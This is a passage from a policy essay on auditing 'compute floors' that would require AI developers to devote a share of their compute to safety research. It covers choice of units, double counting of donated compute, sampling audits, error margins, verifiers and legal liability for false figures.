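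Lu (2025) warns in *Compute Monitoring* that US rules requiring providers to give access to encrypted customer data, or tools to decrypt it, raise concerns under the First and Fourth Amendments. Reporting monthly totals of GPU-hours raises fewer of these problems than inspecting code or conversations.

### Counting donated compute once

Work done outside a developer can also make its safety effort look too large. If compute the developer donates to nonprofit safety groups counts as safety work, the developer has to keep that compute in its base, as an earlier section explained.

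Two developers could also claim the same research. Suppose each has 100 units of compute and uses 15 for safety, and the first donates another 5 to a nonprofit whose staff the second pays. If both count the donated units, each reports 20 percent, and together they report 40 units of safety compute when only 35 exist. The same problem arises with the research tax credit within corporate groups. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2006) explains that group members need a single method of dividing the credit so that they don't together claim more than 100 percent of it. Under a compute floor, the company that supplied the chips should get the credit for them. The second developer's spending on staff would count toward its labor floor, if it has one.

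A donation could also count under two rules at the same company. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute is subject to AI Futures Project's minimums of 70 percent for external inference and 25 percent for safety, and donates 25 units to a safety group that uses them to run the donor's models. If the donor counted those 25 units both as safety work and as service to an outside customer, it would need only 45 other units of external inference, leaving up to 30 units for capabilities work instead of 5. To prevent this, each GPU-hour should count toward only one minimum.

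A nonprofit may not use donated compute credits until the following year, or may never use them. The tax credit counts prepaid contract research in the year the research takes place. A floor could likewise count donated compute when the nonprofit uses it. Donating more compute than the nonprofit's researchers can use would then add little to the donor's safety share, so the donor might also offer money for staff.

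## Choosing a unit and auditing the figures

The examples so far have not specified a unit of compute. A legal rule has to name one, and that choice alone can change a developer's safety share severalfold.

### GPU-hours, H100-equivalents, operations and dollars

A GPU-hour measures how long a chip is in use, but not how many operations it performs. Suppose a safety team uses 10 of a developer's 100 GPU-hours at 20 percent utilization, while everyone else's chips run at 40 percent. The safety team performs the equivalent of 2 GPU-hours at full speed, and everyone else performs the equivalent of 36. Safety's share is then 10 percent of GPU-hours but only 5.3 percent of operations. For safety to get 20 percent of operations at those rates, the developer would have to give it a third of the GPU-hours.

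The gap widens if the chips differ too. Suppose the safety team has H100s that cost $2 an hour, while everyone else has newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast and cost $3.

| Unit | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Dollars | $20 | $270 | 6.9% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 10 | 225 | 4.3% |
| Operations (H100-hours at full speed) | 2 | 90 | 2.2% |

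This developer meets a 5 percent floor in GPU-hours or dollars and misses it in the other two units.

GPU-hours are the easiest unit to check because scheduling software and cloud bills already record them. But a company could meet a floor set in GPU-hours with its oldest chips. H100-equivalents correct for this. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* bases the conversion on processing performance, which is most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference.

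The conversion still leaves some choice, because a chip has a different peak speed for each number format it supports. If the newer chips in the example counted as 5 H100s instead of 2.5, safety's share would fall from 4.3 to 2.2 percent. A developer whose safety team had the newer chips would prefer the higher ratio. Dean and Larsen propose that each developer publish its conversion ratios. A regulator could go further and set one ratio per chip for the whole industry.

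Operations are a poor unit for a floor, although they suit the legal thresholds for individual models. A floor measured in operations would give little credit for safety research that uses chips inefficiently, such as work in which researchers keep stopping a model to inspect its internal activity. It would, however, also give no credit for chips that a safety team holds and barely uses. H100-equivalent hours are probably the best compromise, if the developer also reports utilization. An auditor could then ask for an explanation if, for example, the safety team's chips were half as busy as other teams' chips.

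### What a dollar of compute buys

Dollar figures depend on how a company pays for its chips. Suppose a developer has 100 identical chips and uses 10 of them for safety. It bought some for $30,000 each and spreads that cost over six years, or $5,000 a year. It rents the rest at $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year. If the safety team has the rented chips and everyone else has the owned ones, safety accounts for 28 percent of the cost. If the safety team has owned chips and everyone else has rented ones, its share is 3 percent. Part of this difference is real, since rent also covers electricity and buildings. But if the accountants spread the purchase price over three years instead of six, the 28 percent would drop to 16 percent with no change in how the chips are used.

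Prices can also vary within one company. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $5 billion in short-term compute expenses in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That was about half of the nearly $10 billion that You estimates the company spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour, a safety team that used a tenth of all GPU-hours would account for 7.5 percent of spending at the long-term price and 15 percent at the short-term price. A drafter could require the company to charge every team the average price, but the dollar share would then equal the share of GPU-hours.

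A base in dollars could also rise or fall because a company signed a different kind of contract. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time.

One advantage of using dollars is that companies already publish them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing separates research from the cost of serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than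 a third to serving customers. If customers had taken exactly a third and research the rest, a 20 percent floor would have required about $1.2 billion of safety work when applied to research compute alone, and $1.8 billion when applied to all compute.

Before the filing, outsiders had to infer the split between training and inference. Epoch AI used a news report that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. It then estimated that inference had cost $2.7 billion, based on $4.5 billion of revenue and the company's reported 40 percent gross margin. By that estimate, inference made up about 40 percent of the combined total.

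The filing is a better source, but Strauss and O'Reilly note that its 2026 results are unaudited and that it does not disclose how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. Nobody can therefore confidently convert the dollars into GPU-hours. Strauss and O'Reilly want standard disclosures like those of US oil and gas producers, which have to report their output, average price and average production cost under common definitions.

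For a compute floor, dollars work better as a cross-check than as the unit. If a developer's compute bill doubled in a quarter while its reported GPU-hours rose by only 10%, an auditor would know to look for chips left out of the report or an unusual rise in prices.

### Capacity or use

A drafter also has to decide whether the base is all the compute a developer could use or only what it does use. These amounts can differ greatly. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimated the computing power in the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers access to computers. The program's mixed machines could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But most were available for only part of the year, and many were already busy with other research. CSET therefore estimated that the program could allocate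 a total of about 3.2 × 10^24 operations to AI projects. Running at full speed for a whole year, the same machines could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 37 times as many.

Frontier developers leave far less of their capacity unused. A base measured by capacity would be simple to audit, because an inspector would only have to count chips, and a developer would gain nothing by calling a busy chip idle. But it would also increase the required safety work by counting racks that don't work yet and spares kept to replace broken chips. A base limited to research can't include idle chips, since they aren't doing research.

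The auditor needs to know the total capacity in any case, because job logs don't record idle chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity. Its logs show 60 units of research, 12 of them for safety, and 25 units for customers, which leaves 15 units unaccounted for. The developer says that all 15 were idle, but its maintenance and power records support only 7. If the rule counts the other 8 as research, the safety share falls from 20 percent to 17.6 percent, which gives the developer a reason to keep good records of its idle chips.

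Idle chips can also inflate the safety total. Suppose a developer with 100 units of research compute reserves 20 for its safety team, which runs jobs on only 12 of them. Counting reserved chips gives safety 20 percent. A strict rule would count all reserved chips in the base but credit safety only for chips running its jobs, which gives 12 percent. That is harsh if the safety team just planned badly, but it gives managers a reason to make sure the team has enough staff and approved projects to use its allocation.

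Reliable access to compute matters as well as the amount. A team that gets chips only when nobody else wants them, and loses them without notice, can't plan a long experiment. The developer's scheduling records would show each job's priority and how often other work interrupted it, so an auditor could compare safety jobs with other jobs.

### The disclosure procedure

Dean and Larsen's procedure begins with a database of every job that runs on a developer's chips. Each entry gives the job's type, its owner or account, the kind of chip, the time period and the GPU-hours. Research entries also list the code and datasets, which are better evidence of a job's purpose than a label chosen by its owner. One sample entry, for a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, includes the names of the training script and the dataset.

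The developer then converts all the hours to one unit. If a GB200 chip counted as 2.5 H100s, the sample job would become 240,000 H100-hours. Next, people and AI systems together classify the jobs as capabilities work or other work. The AI systems are presumably needed because a large developer runs far more jobs than people could read. Finally, the developer estimates its idle compute.

The published disclosure would include the result, an explanation of the method, the conversion ratios and descriptions of a sample of projects. It would also give possible mistakes, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate.

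A drafter can require reports every two weeks without applying the floor to each report. A quarterly floor would allow for training runs that start and stop, but it has to use the quarter's totals rather than an average of the reported percentages. Suppose a developer uses 20 of 50 units of compute for safety in one period and 15 of 150 in the next. The two percentages average 25 percent, but safety received only 17.5 percent of the total compute.

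An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this work into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the developer claims, and confirming that there is no hidden compute. Good logs help with the first task, but the second requires evidence from outside them, such as purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use.

### Sampling projects by size

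In Dean and Larsen's sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, a project with 10 percent of the category's compute is a hundred times as likely to be picked in each draw as one with 0.1 percent. A developer gains little by splitting a large misclassified project into many small ones, because the chance of picking one of the pieces is the same as the chance of picking the original.

If a fraction p of the category's compute is misclassified, and projects can come up more than once, the chance that n draws include at least one misclassified project is

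1 − (1 − p)^n

With 30 draws, the chance of finding at least one misclassified project is 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is misclassified, but only 26 percent if a hundredth is. At the 95 percent confidence level, a clean sample of 30 is consistent with errors of up to about 9.5 percent of the category. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 draws. Regular reports can provide enough, since 26 reports a year with 30 projects each give 780 draws.

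These figures hold only if a reader who sees a misclassified project will recognize it, which is doubtful if the developer wrote the description. The auditor should be able to read the code and interview the staff. The auditor should also choose the projects, and only after the developer has submitted its records, so that nobody can revise the selected entries first.

An auditor using Dean and Larsen's sample would miss capabilities research that the developer has recorded as customer service or idle time. If the floor is a percentage of research compute, the auditor would need a separate sample from each category outside the base to find it.

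### Customer data that the company does not keep

Zero data retention agreements forbid a company from keeping a customer's data, so the auditor has no conversations to read. Dean and Larsen's log also lacks transcripts from the systems that monitor this traffic.

An auditor can't assume that the missing transcripts resemble the available ones, because an employee who wanted to hide research would choose an account that keeps no records. But the missing transcripts can change the safety share only by a limited amount. The example developer does 68 units of research, including 4 units of safety work, and uses another 21 units to serve customers. Suppose 6 of those 21 leave no transcripts. Even if all 6 were secretly research, the safety share would be 5.4 percent instead of 5.9 percent. The developer could report the size of this traffic separately so that readers could calculate the worst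 case.

To check who holds these accounts, the auditor could start with the largest. A hospital or bank with a long billing history is unlikely to be a cover for the developer's own research. A new account that uses thousands of chips and belongs to an unknown company would warrant closer checking.

### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram shows seven kinds of attack, five at the logging stage and two between the database and the public disclosure. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even with those incentives.

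The estimate is a judgment about a system that Dean and Larsen were still proposing, so it rests on argument rather than an observed error rate. It also depends on the extra measures working against a company determined to defeat them. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they hope others will help make the proposal workable. A drafter should treat 6 percent as a plausible target.

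The effect on a floor would depend on where the error falls. Each row of the table assumes that the developer reports exactly the minimum, and the last two columns give the actual share for safety.

| Error | 5% floor | 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Work equal to 6% of the base is falsely reported as safety | 0% | 19% |
| 6% of the base is missing from the accounts | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| 6% of the reported safety work is false | 4.7% | 23.5% |

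In the worst case, a developer could meet a 5 percent floor with no safety work, while a 25 percent floor would still secure about three quarters of the required safety work. To guarantee a real 5 percent in that case, a regulator would have to require a reported 11 percent, and to guarantee 25 percent, a reported 31 percent. A low starting floor, such as the roughly 5 percent that AI Futures Project proposes, is therefore the hardest to verify relative to its size.

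The worst case is probably too pessimistic for a floor. Dean and Larsen made their estimate for a cap, which requires auditors to find capabilities work wherever a company may have hidden it. Under a floor, the company has to report the safety work it wants credit for. At 5 percent, that work is a small total, so auditors could examine every large project in it instead of a sample. If they kept false claims to a tenth of the reported safety work, and 6 percent of the base was still missing, the real share would be 4.2 percent.

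Honest mistakes also matter less than deliberate ones, because they go in both directions and partly cancel out over many reports. A cheating developer will make only errors that favor it. If an auditor's corrections nearly always lower the safety share, that is a warning sign of cheating.

Stronger technical checks may eventually reduce the error further. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on a data center's network capture evidence of what the chips are doing. The developer commits to a set of records before it knows which ones a verifier will examine. The verifier then picks some at random and checks them on computers with no outside connection, for example by running the same job again. Because it checks only a sample, the verifier repeats only a small part of the work.

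In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, writes that these tools aren't ready to deploy. Even if they were ready, someone would still have to judge whether the research makes models safer, because running a job again can confirm only that it did what the log records.

### Who could check the figures

In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) says that the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference can be verified now or in the near future. Separating safety research from capabilities research is harder, and no single group is well placed to do all of it.

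Outside auditors can have broad access, but they also need expertise and independence. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Stan also reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. METR could hardly have studied OpenAI's models without using them, and the payment does not show that it was lenient with the company. For routine audits, though, developers could pay fees to a regulator that chooses and pays the auditor.

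Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months and can learn which projects staff regard as safety research. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Besides monitoring the company's figures, they would verify safety practices and report incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will accept these evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of any slowdown depends on the whole industry. Evaluators invited by the company could lose their access after an unwelcome finding, so a binding floor should give them a legal right to stay.

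Cloud providers' sales records can help find missing compute, within the limits described in the previous section. Independent estimates provide a rougher check on capacity. Epoch AI publishes estimates of five developers' compute with 90 percent intervals, and a disclosure far below a developer's interval would need an explanation.

Employees are the best source on misclassification, because the engineer who runs a "safety" project knows what it is really for. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so the people who maintain the compute logs may not qualify. A drafter could extend the protections to anyone who reports a false compute figure, including contractors.

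### Liability for a false figure

Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety appeared in a voluntary publication, where a mistake has few legal consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first disclose this figure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires of large developers. They would then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a regulation with strong enough penalties.

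SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer is following its framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the savings from missing a floor. If a developer spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and 68 percent of it goes to research, falling one percentage point short of a floor based on research compute saves $68 million. Even if each of six or seven false reports in the quarter counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about a tenth of those savings.

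Misstating the figure in a financial filing carries more legal risk. Under US securities law, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, and executives who knowingly certify false periodic financial reports can go to prison. Whistleblowers can receive a share of large penalties. But these laws protect investors, so a court would ask whether the safety figure mattered to someone deciding whether to buy shares. A company might argue that a shortfall of a few percentage points in safety research had only increased its profits.

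A floor therefore needs its own penalty, proportional to the shortfall. If auditors catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed four times the saving to make cheating unprofitable on average. The law could also require the developer to make up the missing safety work. It should penalize honest errors less, or companies will hide the discrepancies that Dean and Larsen want them to publish.

Liability has less effect on people who don't know that a figure is false. Dean and Larsen warn of conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about, though they expect liability to make companies do a good deal of internal checking.

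### Simple bases and finer ones

Every exclusion from the base creates a boundary that an auditor has to check. A drafter can avoid this by keeping some harmless work in the base and lowering the percentage to compensate. Suppose 5 of the example developer's 68 units of research compute go to office use and narrow product development. If those 5 are excluded, a 20 percent floor on the remaining 63 units requires 12.6 units of safety work. An 18.5 percent floor on all 68 units requires about the same amount, and the auditor doesn't have to identify the 5 units.

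The disadvantage is that one percentage can't suit every company. If another developer also has 68 units but 15 are harmless, the finer rule would require 10.6 units of safety work, while the simple one would require 12.6, or 19 percent more. The simple rule would also slightly discourage harmless work, since each additional unit of it would add 0.185 units to the safety work required.

Measuring small categories precisely is rarely worth the trouble. An auditor's time would be better spent checking the safety total, where errors matter five times as much under a 20 percent floor.

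A finer base is much easier to justify when a category is large, varies widely between developers and is well documented. Serving customers meets these conditions, because it may use close to a third of a developer's compute and generates bills and account histories. Evaluations and office use are smaller, and an auditor often can't separate them from other internal work without judging people's intentions.
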